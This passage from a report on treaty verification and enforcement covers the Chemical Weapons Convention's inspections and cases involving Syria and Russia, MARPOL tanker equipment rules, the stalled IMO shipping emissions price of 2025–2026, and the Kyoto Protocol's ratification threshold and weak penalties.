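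The companies obtained high thresholds, exemptions for whole industries such as oil refining and brewing, and a say in the "facility agreement" that sets the rules for repeated visits to a plant. They also obtained managed access, under which the host government can negotiate limits on what inspectors see, such as covered equipment or a closed room, as long as it addresses the inspectors' concern in another way.

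Kathleen Bailey, of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, doubted that this would protect secrets. In a mock inspection at an American rocket-fuel plant, analysts took samples from outside the building and worked out both the classified ingredients and much of the production process. William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, replied that escorts would control how inspectors used their instruments. Bailey answered that an inspector could take a sample secretly, with a device hidden in a pen. Her experiment was good evidence that sampling can reveal secrets, but it also showed why sampling is useful to inspectors, since the same kind of traces could expose a factory making nerve agent.

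### The three schedules

The Convention sorts the chemicals it monitors into three lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. At the hearing, Joe Biden, then the committee's senior Democrat, gave the numbers of American plants.

| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Weapons and their immediate ingredients, with little or no commercial use | Ingredients with limited commercial uses | Chemicals with wide commercial uses |
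| Example | Sarin, a nerve agent | Thiodiglycol | Phosgene, a First World War gas now used to make plastics |
| American plants covered in 1997 | 11 | Fewer than 35 | About 100 |
| Trade with non-parties | Banned from the start | Banned from April 2000 | Allowed with a certificate |

A state may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medicine or protection against attack. Up to 1,800 other American plants had to fill in a three-page form because they made large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals. The United States had roughly 20,000 chemical plants at the time, so about nine in ten had nothing to report.

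The lists determine what governments must declare and what inspectors may routinely check, but the ban covers any toxic chemical used as a weapon. That includes chlorine, which is on none of the lists because water treatment and industry use so much of it.

FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* reprints the treaty's rules for Schedule 2 chemicals, which include thiodiglycol. An ink factory that uses 800 kilograms of thiodiglycol a year is below the one-tonne threshold and does not have to declare it. At 5 tonnes, the factory must declare its location, what it does with the chemical and how much it expects to use the next year. Above 10 tonnes, it can also be inspected. Inspectors give at least 48 hours' notice, stay for up to 96 hours and come no more than twice a year. They compare the factory's records with its declaration, look for diverted material and take samples to check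 for undeclared listed chemicals.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, runs these inspections. Reinsch expected it to visit about 40 commercial sites a year in the United States. Routine visits can catch cheating at a declared factory, but a government that builds a secret factory will not declare it. The treaty therefore also lets any party request a challenge inspection at any site, declared or not.

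### Trade bans in three stages

The Convention restricted trade with non-parties, as the ozone treaty had done, but gave industry time to adjust. The ban on trading Schedule 1 chemicals with non-parties applied at once. For the first three years, a party could still sell Schedule 2 chemicals to a non-party if the buyer's government certified who would use them and for what, and that nobody would resell them. After that, parties could neither sell Schedule 2 chemicals to non-parties nor buy from them. vLex's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, a copy of the American rules, applies the Schedule 2 ban after 28 April 2000.

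Schedule 3 chemicals needed the same certificates. The parties were to consider stricter measures after five years but never agreed on a ban, and BIS, the American export-control agency, still asks for certificates. Phosgene and similar chemicals are worth far more to ordinary industry than those in Schedule 2, so a ban would have cost the parties more.

Joining the Convention did not guarantee free trade in chemicals, either. Reinsch told senators that the United States could keep refusing chemicals to Iran and Libya even if they ratified, because the Australia Group's controls would remain. The Senate made this a condition of its approval, and Clinton (1997), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, certified that the treaty did not oblige the United States to weaken its export controls. Several developing countries objected, since the Convention also promises its members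 trade in chemicals for peaceful purposes.

### Did the trade bans move the US Senate?

The Senate approved the Convention by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, and President Bill Clinton ratified it the next day, four days before it took effect. Staying out would have exposed American companies to the Convention's trade sanctions. Biden reminded the hearing that the United States had itself insisted on those sanctions under both Reagan and Bush.

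In August 1996 the heads of 53 chemical firms warned that they could lose "hundreds of millions of dollars in overseas sales" if the Senate rejected the Chemical Weapons Convention. A supporter quoted elsewhere in the Congressional Record (1997) put the loss at $600 million a year, or 1% of the $60 billion in chemical exports.

The loss was probably even smaller. The industry association later estimated, as reported by RPC, that the bans threatened at most $227 million (0.38%) of annual exports and $426 million of imports. Together these total $653 million, so the earlier $600 million figure may have included imports. The Republican paper argued that American firms could make most of the imported chemicals themselves and might even gain. The main ban, on Schedule 2 chemicals, was also still three years away.

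The timing also counts against trade as the main cause. The 53 executives had already written their letter when the Clinton administration, lacking support, withdrew the treaty from a planned vote in September 1996. Their estimates did not rise over the following months, but the 65th ratification set a deadline and the administration won over several important Republicans.

*Senate Gives Advice and Consent; U.S. Becomes Original CWC Party* (Leklem, 1997) describes the White House's concessions to the Senate. The White House accepted 28 conditions and agreed to merge the government's arms control agency into the State Department, as part of a wider reorganisation. Clinton also promised in writing to consider withdrawing if other members used the treaty's clauses on technical cooperation to spread chemical weapons. Trent Lott, the Republican leader in the Senate, cited that letter, the advice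 of military commanders and the credibility of two presidents as reasons for his support. Bob Dole, whose opposition had helped sink the vote in 1996, changed sides the day before the 1997 vote.

The United States also gave up little military capability by ratifying. Congress had voted in 1985 to end production and start destroying the old weapons, so the treaty mostly required other countries to do the same. The OPCW was about to choose its leaders and settle its procedures, and a government that stayed out would have had no say in these first decisions.

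The bans probably mattered most through their effect on the companies. Although the penalty was worth less than half a percent of exports, it gave a powerful industry a reason to support inspections of its own factories. Opponents' best argument was that the treaty would burden American business, which was hard to sustain when the largest chemical producers were lobbying for ratification. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* treated the industry's incentive as grounds for suspicion and suggested that the companies wanted to sell dangerous chemicals to countries like Iran. Webber called such charges shameful.

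Twelve more states, including China and South Korea, ratified in the four days after the United States did, bringing the number of founding members to 87. They had the same deadline, so American ratification may not have decided the matter for all of them. Its influence on Russia was clearer. Opponents in the Senate had wanted to wait until Russia ratified, while supporters argued that Russia would not want to leave the United States to set the rules. Russia ratified that November.

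### Destroying the stockpiles

Eight states eventually declared about 72,300 tonnes of chemical agents.

| State | Declared stockpile (tonnes) | Share | Destruction completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | About 40,000 | 55% | September 2017 |
| United States | About 27,800 | 38% | July 2023 |
| Six others | About 4,500 | 6% | Between 2007 and 2018 |

During the Senate debate, an opponent put the combined share of the United States, Russia and China at 99%. China declared former production sites but no stockpile.

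Russia could not easily pay to destroy its chemical weapons in the 1990s, so other governments helped. The United States spent about $1 billion, mostly on a plant at Shchuchye, near the Urals, where Russia kept nerve agent in artillery shells and missile warheads. Germany gave several hundred million euros for other sites, and Britain, Canada and others also contributed. Congress blocked construction money for Shchuchye for a time, partly because it doubted that Russia had declared its full stockpile. Donor governments could defend the expense at home more easily than most foreign aid because it removed weapons that might otherwise have leaked or fallen into the wrong hands.

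The treaty gave members ten years to destroy their weapons and allowed an extension to April 2012. Russia and the United States missed both deadlines. The United States was late mainly because of technical trouble and local opposition to burning the weapons. The other parties asked for regular progress reports but imposed no penalty, and only Iran voted against that arrangement. Leniency was sensible while both countries were plainly still destroying their stocks, though the other parties might have been less patient with a small state.

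### Syria before and after it joined

Syria stayed out of the Convention for sixteen years despite the trade bans, and joined only under the threat of military force. On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a suburban area near Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes. Russia, Syria's ally, then agreed with Washington on a plan for Syria to join the treaty and give up its weapons. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes, and ships had carried the last of it out of the country by June 2014.

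Bashar al-Assad's government kept using chemical weapons after Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Investigators found that it had dropped chlorine on several towns and used sarin at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, killing more than 80 people. Chlorine was easy to obtain legally, but the sarin suggested that Syria had hidden part of its programme or rebuilt it.

The Security Council had promised in 2013 to act if Syria broke the agreement. But Russia and China vetoed sanctions in February 2017, and that November Russia vetoed an extension of the joint UN and OPCW team that had been identifying those responsible for chemical attacks. In 2018 the parties to the Convention, where no state has a veto, voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify attackers itself. After its investigators blamed the Syrian air force, the parties voted 87 to 15 in April 2021 to suspend Syria's voting rights and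 bar it from office, the first time they had punished a member this way. Losing its vote mattered little to a government fighting for survival, and *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) notes that the Security Council remained blocked on anything stronger.

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new authorities invited inspectors in. In July 2026 the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, according to the Syrian state news agency's report *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support* (Eyon, 2026). In August the organisation verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Assad's government had never declared (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). A first chemical missile was destroyed in November (Shatta, *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage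 des armes chimiques*, 2026). Inspectors had complained for years about gaps in Syria's declaration but could not close them until the government changed.

### The nerve agent attacks attributed to Russia

In March 2018, just over five months after Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile, a nerve agent poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Both survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after handling a discarded perfume bottle that contained the poison. Britain identified the agent as a Novichok, one of a family of agents that Soviet scientists had developed in secret, and blamed officers of Russian military intelligence. The OPCW's laboratories confirmed the identification but did not say who was responsible. Russia denied involvement.

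More than twenty countries expelled Russian diplomats, and the United States imposed sanctions. In 2019 the parties added Novichok agents to Schedule 1, their first change to the lists, and Russia accepted it. Supporters in the 1997 Senate debate had known of reports that Russia was developing new agents, and had argued that the parties could add them to the lists later.

In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny collapsed on a flight in Siberia. Laboratories in Germany, France and Sweden, and then the OPCW, found a Novichok-type nerve agent. It was not on the new list, but the general ban still covered it. The European Union and Britain sanctioned Russian officials. In October 2021, 45 parties sent Russia formal questions under the Convention, and Russia answered with questions of its own.

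The United States concluded in 2024 that Russian forces had also used the choking agent chloropicrin against Ukrainian troops. By then, the parties had declined to re-elect Russia to the Executive Council. But according to Wasil, the OPCW had not opened an official investigation into the allegations by November 2024.

Russia has no veto in the OPCW, so the parties could suspend its voting rights by a two-thirds majority, as they did Syria's, but they have not tried. Suspension would not stop an intelligence service from using a few grams of poison, and it might lead Russia to leave and take its chemical industry out of the inspection system. The penalties that hurt Russia, such as expelling diplomats and imposing sanctions, came from governments acting on their own or with allies. Members can use the treaty to expose a powerful state's violations, but they have found it very hard to punish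 that state.

### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

On paper, the challenge inspection is the Convention's strongest tool. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, describe an inspection that can start within 12 hours of notification and that the accused state cannot refuse. The Executive Council can stop a request only if three-quarters of its members (31 of 41) vote to reject it within 12 hours, and the accused state has no vote.

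Even after the inspectors reach the country, its government has up to 108 hours to let them into the site. With the 12 hours' notice, that gives it up to five days. It would struggle to remove all trace of a large production line in that time, but it could empty a small laboratory.

No party has ever made such a request. Governments seldom explain why in public, so their reasons must partly be inferred. The accuser has to name a site, which may reveal how its spies found it. If inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim that they have cleared it. Russia could also have answered a British request by demanding access to Britain's defence laboratory at Porton Down, a few miles from Salisbury. In Syria, the OPCW could investigate attacks and question the government's declaration by other means, so Syria's accusers had less need of a challenge inspection.

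The United States has also weakened the Convention's inspections. Its 1998 implementing law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, an exception the treaty does not contain. One of the Senate's 28 conditions also forbids inspectors to send samples taken in the United States to laboratories abroad. Any other government that wants to limit an inspection can cite those rules.

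## Oil tankers and ship emissions

Inspectors can find a suspected chemical plant more easily than they can identify a tanker that dumped oil far from land, because the ship may leave only a slick and no witnesses. Governments spent two decades trying to limit what tanker crews discharged, then began to regulate how owners equipped the ships as well. *Regime design matters* (1994), by the political scientist Ronald Mitchell, compares the two approaches. A proposed price on ships' greenhouse gas emissions would be part of the same treaty as the equipment rules. The United States used threats to get the equipment rules adopted and, in 2025, to stop the emissions price.

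### Limits on dumping oil at sea

When a tanker unloads, about 0.4% of its cargo, some 400 tonnes on an average ship, clings to the tanks, according to Mitchell's *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (1995). Crews used to fill some of the empty tanks with seawater as ballast, to keep the ship stable, and wash others with seawater. Pumping the oily water overboard was the cheapest way to get rid of it. By the 1970s tankers were discharging about a million tonnes of oil a year this way, twice as much as accidents spilled.

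Britain wanted to restrict these discharges everywhere. Germany, the Netherlands, the United States and others thought regulation unnecessary or bad for their shipping, so the agreement of 1954 covered only the water within 50 miles of a coast. There, what a tanker pumped out could contain no more than 100 parts of oil per million. In 1962 governments extended the limit to new tankers in all waters. They rewrote the rules in 1969, and the new limits took effect in 1978:

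- Within 50 miles of land, a discharge must leave no visible trace.
- Farther out, a tanker may release no more than 60 litres of oil per mile.
- Over a whole voyage, it may release no more than one fifteen-thousandth of its cargo capacity.

A tanker that carries 100,000 tonnes may discharge just under 7 tonnes of oil per voyage, about 98% less than the usual 400. Shell had promoted a method called load on top that could achieve this without new equipment. The crew collects the oily water in one tank, lets the oil float up, drains the water from underneath and loads the next cargo on top of what remains. Oil companies supported the new limits partly because they expected governments to demand expensive equipment otherwise.

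Almost nobody could check whether tankers obeyed the discharge limits. Captains had to record their discharges in a book, but this relied on them to report their own violations. Aircraft could photograph a slick, but the photographs often didn't show which tanker had left it or how many litres it had released per mile.

The voyage limit was easier to check in principle, because a tanker that arrived to load oil and had spotless tanks must have dumped its residue. But only ports in oil-exporting states could make that check. Those states had little interest in pollution, and a port that inspected ships risked losing them to a neighbour that did not. An oil industry official told Mitchell that there was no record of any prosecution under the voyage limit.

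Penalties were just as weak. A government that detected a violation on the high seas had to send its evidence to the flag state, the country that registers the ship. Flag states earn fees from registration, so a strict one would lose shipowners to more lenient ones. Between 1983 and 1990, fewer than 15% of these referrals led to a fine, and the average fine never exceeded $7,000. The owner of a tanker reported to its flag state could therefore expect to pay about $1,000 on average, not counting slicks that were never traced to a ship.

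### Equipment that others could check

In 1973 governments negotiated a broader treaty on pollution from ships, known as MARPOL, and in 1978 they amended it before it took effect. The amended treaty kept the discharge limits and added requirements for separate ballast tanks and crude oil washing equipment. Separate ballast tanks have their own pipes, so ballast water never touches oil. Crude oil washing equipment sprays the cargo tanks with some of the cargo during unloading, so the ship can deliver most of the residue.

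An owner cannot easily evade these rules alone, because buying a tanker also involves a shipyard, an insurer and a classification society, which is a private body that surveys ships and certifies their construction. All of them would know about missing equipment before the ship sailed. John Foxwell of Shell told Mitchell that tankers "cannot get insurance without certification, and can't get certification without compliance". Flag states, or classification societies acting for them, also issue a pollution certificate, which any port can check against the ship. Under the treaty, ports must detain or turn away a tanker that fails this check.

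Equipment rules also leave far fewer possible violations to monitor. A tanker that makes ten trips a year for thirty years could break the voyage limit 300 times, but it can be built without the required tanks only once. Most checks took place during existing safety or customs surveys and port inspections, so they cost governments little.

### What Mitchell found

Both sets of rules applied to the same ships, states and companies in the same years, so differences in power or in attitudes to pollution cannot easily explain a difference in compliance. If anything, compliance with the discharge limits should have been higher, because governments had adopted them unanimously and they were cheaper to follow. Several shipping powers had opposed the equipment rules, and one analyst predicted in 1978 that the cost of separate ballast tanks would make compliance "negligible".

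Mitchell used a commercial register of the world's tankers to see what each large ship had on board at the end of 1991.

| Large tankers built | Equipment required | Share that had it |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 or earlier | Separate ballast tanks or crude oil washing | 94% |
| 1980–82 | Separate ballast tanks | 98% |
| After 1982 | Both | 98% |

Nobody kept a register of oil discharges from tankers. Surveys by oil companies from 1972 to 1977 showed that their own tankers had cut discharges but still released about three times what the voyage limit would allow. Independent carriers, which ran two-thirds of the fleet, released about thirty times the limit. Later studies by the US National Academy of Sciences assumed that half the world's tankers were violating the limit in 1981 and 15 to 20% in 1989.

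The evidence on compliance with the discharge limits is much rougher than the evidence on equipment. The surveys ended the year before the voyage limit took legal effect, and the Academy's figures are assumptions. If the 1989 assumption was right, compliance with the discharge limits had reached 80 to 85% by then, and the gap in compliance between the discharge and equipment rules was narrower than the survey figures suggest. Some of that improvement may have come from the new equipment, which left crews with less oil to dump.

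Mitchell also asked whether owners would have done the same without a treaty. The price of oil explains most of what happened with load on top. An oil company that carried its own cargo could save almost $15,000 a trip by keeping the residue, and these companies cut their discharges faster after oil prices rose in 1973. Independent carriers were paid for the oil they loaded, regardless of how much they delivered, so dumping the residue cost them nothing.

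Crude oil washing paid for itself too, saving the operator about $9,000 a voyage. *Crude Oil Washing Implementation and Operating Procedures*, by Barker and Allsop of BP Shipping, describes how it became standard on very large tankers as a way to reduce the time spent washing tanks with water. Its spread is therefore weaker evidence that the treaty had an effect, although independent carriers, which had shown little interest in load on top, also installed it.

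Separate ballast tanks are the best test of whether owners will comply with a demanding rule. The tanks added about $5 million to the price of a new tanker, took up cargo space and raised costs by $1,500 a voyage, with no commercial benefit. Among older tankers, whose owners could choose, 89% had crude oil washing and only 36% had separate ballast tanks. Yet 98% of the tankers that were required to have separate tanks had them. Downs and colleagues suspected that states comply with treaties mainly when the treaties require little, but owners followed this rule even though it was expensive.

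Mitchell concedes that the equipment may have cost more than the pollution it prevented was worth. A discharge limit that crews obeyed would have protected the sea more cheaply. But unlike many other controls, the equipment rules did not rely on the crew's willingness to comply, because water in a separate ballast tank cannot pick up oil. Proposals to monitor AI chips instead of AI research borrow the idea of checking equipment, but the same chip can do both permitted and forbidden work.

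### Flags, shipyards and ports

MARPOL could take effect only once 15 states that together had at least half the world's merchant tonnage had ratified it. A ship's tonnage counts toward the state that registers it, so the clause gave weight to countries such as Liberia and Panama, which register large fleets for foreign owners. Only three states had ratified the 1973 text by the time of the second conference, and the treaty did not take effect until 1983.

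The delay did less harm than it might have, because the equipment deadlines depended on when a ship was built. An owner ordering a tanker in 1980 expected to use it for decades and could not be sure the treaty would fail. By 1981 shipyards were already building separate ballast tanks into new tankers.

Once the treaty was in force, shipowners could not avoid its requirements by registering their ships in a non-party state. Parties must give the ships of non-parties "no more favourable treatment" than their own, so a tanker without the equipment risked losing access to their ports under any flag. The effect was similar to that of the ozone treaty's ban on trade with non-parties, but the rule applied to individual ships, and an owner could comply even if the flag state never joined.

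| What the state does | Its leverage | The limit on that leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Registers ships | Can delay the treaty, certifies ships, prosecutes violations at sea | Owners can change flags |
| Builds ships | Can refuse to build ships that break the rules | Reaches only new ships, and buyers can use another country's yards |
| Is home to shipowners | Can regulate or tax the companies | Companies can move their business abroad |
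| Receives ships | Can inspect, detain or turn away any ship | Works only if owners need its ports |

Port states had the strongest position, because an owner can change flags but cannot easily give up the ports where its customers are. In 1982 the maritime authorities of fourteen European states each agreed to inspect a quarter of the ships entering their ports every year. Several of their governments had voted against separate ballast tanks, yet all fourteen checked for the certificates. Detention cost an owner several thousand dollars a day, and refitting a ship could cost millions. Reports to the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, show that missing or inaccurate certificates fell from 9% to 1% between 1984 and 1990.

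These powers depended on the treaty. No state detained a tanker for lacking the equipment until MARPOL took effect, not even the United States, which had demanded the rules.

### The American threat of the 1970s

By the early 1970s the United States had replaced Britain as the main advocate of controls, and it had more power to influence other states (Mitchell, *Intentional Oil Pollution*, 1993). In 1972 Congress threatened in legislation to require double hulls and separate ballast tanks on American tankers and on any foreign tanker entering an American port. The oil companies, most of them American, opposed separate tanks at first but came to prefer a common international rule to a purely American one. Many shipping states accepted the tanks to avoid a more expensive requirement for double bottoms. The 1973 conference voted 30 to 7 to require separate ballast tanks on large new tankers.

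After a series of tanker accidents in American waters, President Jimmy Carter proposed in 1977 to extend the rule to all tankers, again threatening to act alone. Greece, Norway and Sweden had opposed separate tanks four years earlier but now saw an advantage in them, because converting existing ships would reduce the fleet's capacity by about 15% and create work for their idle tankers. Most other states thought conversion far too expensive, and the oil industry proposed crude oil washing instead for older ships.

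Mitchell doubts that the United States could have brought about the same change by itself. From the late 1960s it accounted for less than 5% of new tankers, less than 7% of registrations and less than 20% of oil imports. Japan had a larger share of all three, and it opposed the rule at both conferences. If the United States alone had required separate tanks, owners could have installed them on enough ships to serve American ports and left the rest unchanged. Governments adopted the rule because of American pressure, but owners followed it because shipyards, insurers and ports in many countries applied it too.

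### A price on ship emissions

Shipping produces about 3% of the world's greenhouse gases. In April 2025 the IMO's environment committee approved an amendment to MARPOL called the Net-Zero Framework, the first measure to combine mandatory emissions limits with a price on emissions across a whole industry. It would cover ships above 5,000 gross tonnage, which emit 85% of international shipping's carbon dioxide. According to the IMO (2025), the part of MARPOL it amends has 108 parties, which together account for 97% of the world's merchant tonnage.

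The framework sets two targets for how much greenhouse gas a ship emits per unit of energy, and both tighten over time. A ship that misses them must buy "remedial units" by paying into a fund, or use surplus credits earned by cleaner ships. In the first years, units would cost $100 a tonne for emissions between the two targets and $380 a tonne for emissions above the looser one.

A ship that emits 20,000 tonnes a year and burns fuel of average 2008 quality would miss both 2028 targets, which are 4% and 17% below that level. It would owe $380 a tonne on the 800 tonnes above the looser target and $100 a tonne on the 2,600 tonnes between the two targets. The total would be $564,000, or about $28 for each tonne it emits. Some island states had asked for a flat levy of $150 a tonne, which would have cost the same ship $3 million.

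The framework regulates conduct more than equipment. A new engine that can burn clean fuel can usually also burn oil, so inspectors can learn little from the engine about a year's emissions. The IMO also counts the emissions from producing a fuel, which can differ greatly between two identical batches of methanol. Port inspectors cannot tell the batches apart by sampling them, so they have to rely on suppliers' certificates. The IMO's account *Marine Environment Protection Committee "back on track" towards consensus* (2026) describes plans for an expert workshop on tracing fuels through the supply chain.

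### The vote to delay it

The committee had approved the draft by 63 votes to 16, with the United States absent from the talks. To be adopted, an amendment needs the support of two-thirds of the parties voting. It then enters into force unless enough parties object, a procedure called tacit acceptance. The IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee (MEPC 83), 7 to 11 April 2025* (2025) gives the expected length of this procedure as 16 months.

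A week before the adoption vote in October 2025, the American secretaries of state, energy and transportation threatened governments that supported the framework. They listed port fees, visa restrictions for ships' crews, bans on vessels entering American ports, and sanctions on officials who promoted climate policies. They argued mainly that the framework would be a global tax, raising shipping costs by 10% or more at the expense of American consumers.

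On 17 October, Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the meeting for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49. Greece, which has one of the world's largest groups of shipowners, abstained, although most of the European Union opposed the delay.

It is impossible to establish how many votes the threats changed. Oil exporters had their own reasons to oppose the framework, and some governments may have had doubts about its cost. Opponents also needed only a simple majority to postpone the measure, which needed two-thirds to pass. The United States never had to carry out its threats, so the vote does not show whether it would have accepted the consequences of doing so.

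The American threats of the 1970s were narrower than those of 2025. They concerned equipment on ships that entered American ports, and a treaty offered owners a cheaper and more uniform alternative. In 2025 the United States threatened penalties for supporting a treaty rule, and a government could avoid them by voting for delay or abstaining. The United States did not need a large fleet to make these threats, because other countries' ships and exporters depended on its market.

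### The talks of 2026

Negotiations resumed in April 2026, when nearly 100 delegations spoke. The framework survived a September round largely intact despite efforts by the United States and oil-producing states to weaken it (Schuler, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*, 2026). In November, a majority of the states that spoke still backed the original design, but the working group could not agree on a text (Ship & Bunker, *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text*, 2026).

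Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reports that several delegations argued MARPOL's air pollution rules do not allow mandatory payments. The United States proposed voluntary rewards instead of a mandatory price. Saudi Arabia, Iraq and others wanted to let companies invest in cleaner shipping projects rather than pay into the fund. Opponents also cited the cost of the transition and the limited supply of clean fuel. The supply problem is real, since biofuels made up only 1.2% of the marine fuel ships reported using in 2025. But a voluntary scheme gives clean fuel producers less reason to expand, and countries that sell oil benefit if clean fuel stays scarce.

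The European Union favours a mandatory price for all ships. Vulnerable island states want more than the framework offered, both deeper cuts and money to adapt. A statement reposted by Sea and Job estimated that the April 2025 deal and existing efficiency rules would reduce emissions by about 10% from 2008 levels, while the IMO's goal for 2030 is at least 20%. Eco-Business' *Asia urged to put own interests, not geopolitics, first* reports the argument that Asia's shipbuilders could gain from the framework.

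The committee ended its meeting on 4 December 2026 without a vote. It agreed instead on an outline for a new text, under which the rules would enter into force in 2029 and ships would have to comply from 2030. Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, reports that the IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, argued that forcing a decision would make the later work on guidelines and verification harder.

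The outline replaces the two targets with a single one that would split in two at an unspecified date, and it includes the investment option. Companies could keep the returns on their investments, so a company might profit when its ship missed the target. A delegate quoted in Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) expected small island states to be "the last to benefit", because companies would choose profitable projects elsewhere. Tonga objected that the text only postpones the main disputes, and Tuvalu's foreign minister raised the possibility of going to the International Court of Justice.

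Delay also affects which ships are built. The World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) warns that each year owners are ordering more ships that will burn fossil fuels for decades. In the 1970s, a date in a treaty was enough to change what shipyards built, even before the treaty took effect. Owners now have less reason to act on a deadline that has already moved from 2027 to 2029 and may move again.

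Supporters still have some leverage. Since 2024 the European Union has charged ships for carbon emitted on voyages to and from its ports, and shipping companies fear a growing patchwork of such rules. *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* (Schuler, 2026) reports that, before the December meeting, 107 shipping organisations urged governments to agree on a workable global system. Oil companies accepted separate ballast tanks for much the same reason. But owners can send their cleanest ships to Europe and run the others elsewhere, a weakness Mitchell also saw in a purely American rule.

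## Climate and plastics, where large producers stayed out or blocked agreement

Opponents of the shipping price had to win a vote to delay it, but in the wider negotiations on climate change and plastics, large producers could do as much damage by refusing to join or withholding consent.

### The Kyoto Protocol and its 55% clause

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 capped the greenhouse gas emissions of each industrial country for 2008 to 2012 but set no caps for developing countries. The caps averaged about 5% below 1990 levels. The European Community accepted a cut of 8%, the United States 7%, and Japan and Canada 6%, while Russia could emit as much as it had in 1990. A country that stayed below its cap could sell its unused allowance to one that exceeded its own.

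The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only after 55 states had ratified it, including enough industrial countries to account for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

| Industrial country or group | Share of the group's 1990 emissions |
|---|---|
| United States | 36.1% |
| European Community (15 members) | 24.2% |
| Russia | 17.4% |
| Japan | 8.5% |
| All others | 13.8% |

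The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only if the countries ratifying it included industrialized countries with at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. At first, no single country could block it. Without the United States the others still held 63.9%, and without Russia they held 82.6%. But the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 in 1997 against any agreement that exempted developing countries, and in March 2001 President George W. Bush rejected the protocol. The remaining countries could then lose only 8.9 percentage points and still reach 55%. Russia, with 17.4%, now had a veto, and Japan was within half a point of having one.

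The remaining countries demanded more concessions. Barrett recounts that Canada and Japan, worried about losing business to American competitors, insisted on generous credit for the carbon their forests absorbed. Russia got its forest allowance nearly doubled, to 33 million tonnes of carbon a year, and still did not ratify. The United States had been the largest likely buyer of Russia's surplus permits, so its refusal left Russia with less to gain from the treaty itself and more reason to ask for something else.

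By 2004 the industrial countries that had ratified the Kyoto Protocol accounted for 44.2% of all industrial countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions, short of the 55% needed for it to take effect. In May of that year the European Union agreed terms for Russia to enter the World Trade Organization, and President Vladimir Putin said Russia would speed up its ratification. Russia ratified in November, which raised the total to 61.6%, and the protocol took effect in February 2005.

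### Caps without a penalty

Barrett compared the caps with actual emissions in 2005. The figures below leave out forests and other land use.

| Country | Cap, relative to base year | Emissions in 2005, relative to base year | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | +15% | +53.3% | 38.3 |
| Canada | −6% | +25.3% | 31.3 |
| New Zealand | 0% | +24.7% | 24.7 |
| United States (not a party) | −7% | +16.3% | 23.3 |
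| Japan | −6% | +6.9% | 12.9 |
| United Kingdom | −12.5% | −14.8% | −2.3 |
| Russia | 0% | −28.7% | −28.7 |
| Ukraine | 0% | −54.7% | −54.7 |

Russia and Ukraine were far below their caps because their economies had collapsed after 1990. Negotiators called their surplus permits "hot air". Japan could comply by buying these permits instead of cutting its own emissions, and Russia would not have to cut anything to supply them.

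The table shows emissions three years before the caps took effect, so it overstates how many countries would miss them. With help from the 2008 recession, all 36 capped countries that stayed in the treaty met their caps, nine by buying credits, but world emissions kept rising.

Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol but later withdrew. The government that ratified it had predicted that emissions would exceed the target by 45% in 2010. In December 2011 a later government gave notice of withdrawal, estimating that Canada would otherwise have to spend about C$14 billion on credits. The withdrawal took effect a year later, just before the end of the first commitment period, and Canada paid no penalty.

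Canada would have lost little more by staying in the Kyoto Protocol than by leaving, because each country had to consent to the cap from which its penalty was deducted. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much would have 130 tonnes taken off its cap for the next period. If it was willing to accept a cap of 1,000 tonnes, it could hold out for 1,130 and lose nothing from the deduction. It could also refuse a new cap altogether, as Japan, Russia and New Zealand did for the second period. The penalty was also not legally binding, since that required an amendment that the parties never adopted.

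Other parties could suspend an offender's right to trade permits, but Barrett doubted they would, because doing so would also hurt some countries that had obeyed the rules. Suspending a large seller would raise permit prices for buyers, and suspending a large buyer would lower them for sellers.

Kyoto also let rich countries pay for cuts in developing countries by buying credits from projects there. Many of the early credits came from destroying HFC-23, a by-product of refrigerant manufacture that is still a problem for the ozone treaty. According to an estimate Barrett cites, destroying it could have cost less than €100 million, saving €4.6 billion in credits. Factories could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerant, which gave them a reason to make more refrigerant. The ozone fund avoided this problem by paying the extra cost of a change instead of a market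 price for it.

### Why a carbon trade ban is difficult

The ozone treaty's parties restricted trade in CFCs and products containing them, but gave up on restricting goods that were made with CFCs and didn't contain them. For carbon dioxide, nearly all traded goods fall into this last category, because the gas is released at factories and power stations and isn't in the goods themselves.

Barrett considers two ways to use trade measures anyway. A government can tax imports according to the carbon emitted in making them. This protects its own firms and limits leakage, but the emissions are hard to calculate, because two identical products from the same country can have very different emissions if their makers bought electricity from different sources. Governments can instead restrict a non-party's trade in general, which requires no such calculation. This could force countries to join, but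 such a severe threat is hard to believe, and poorer countries would ask who had the right to decide what they owed.

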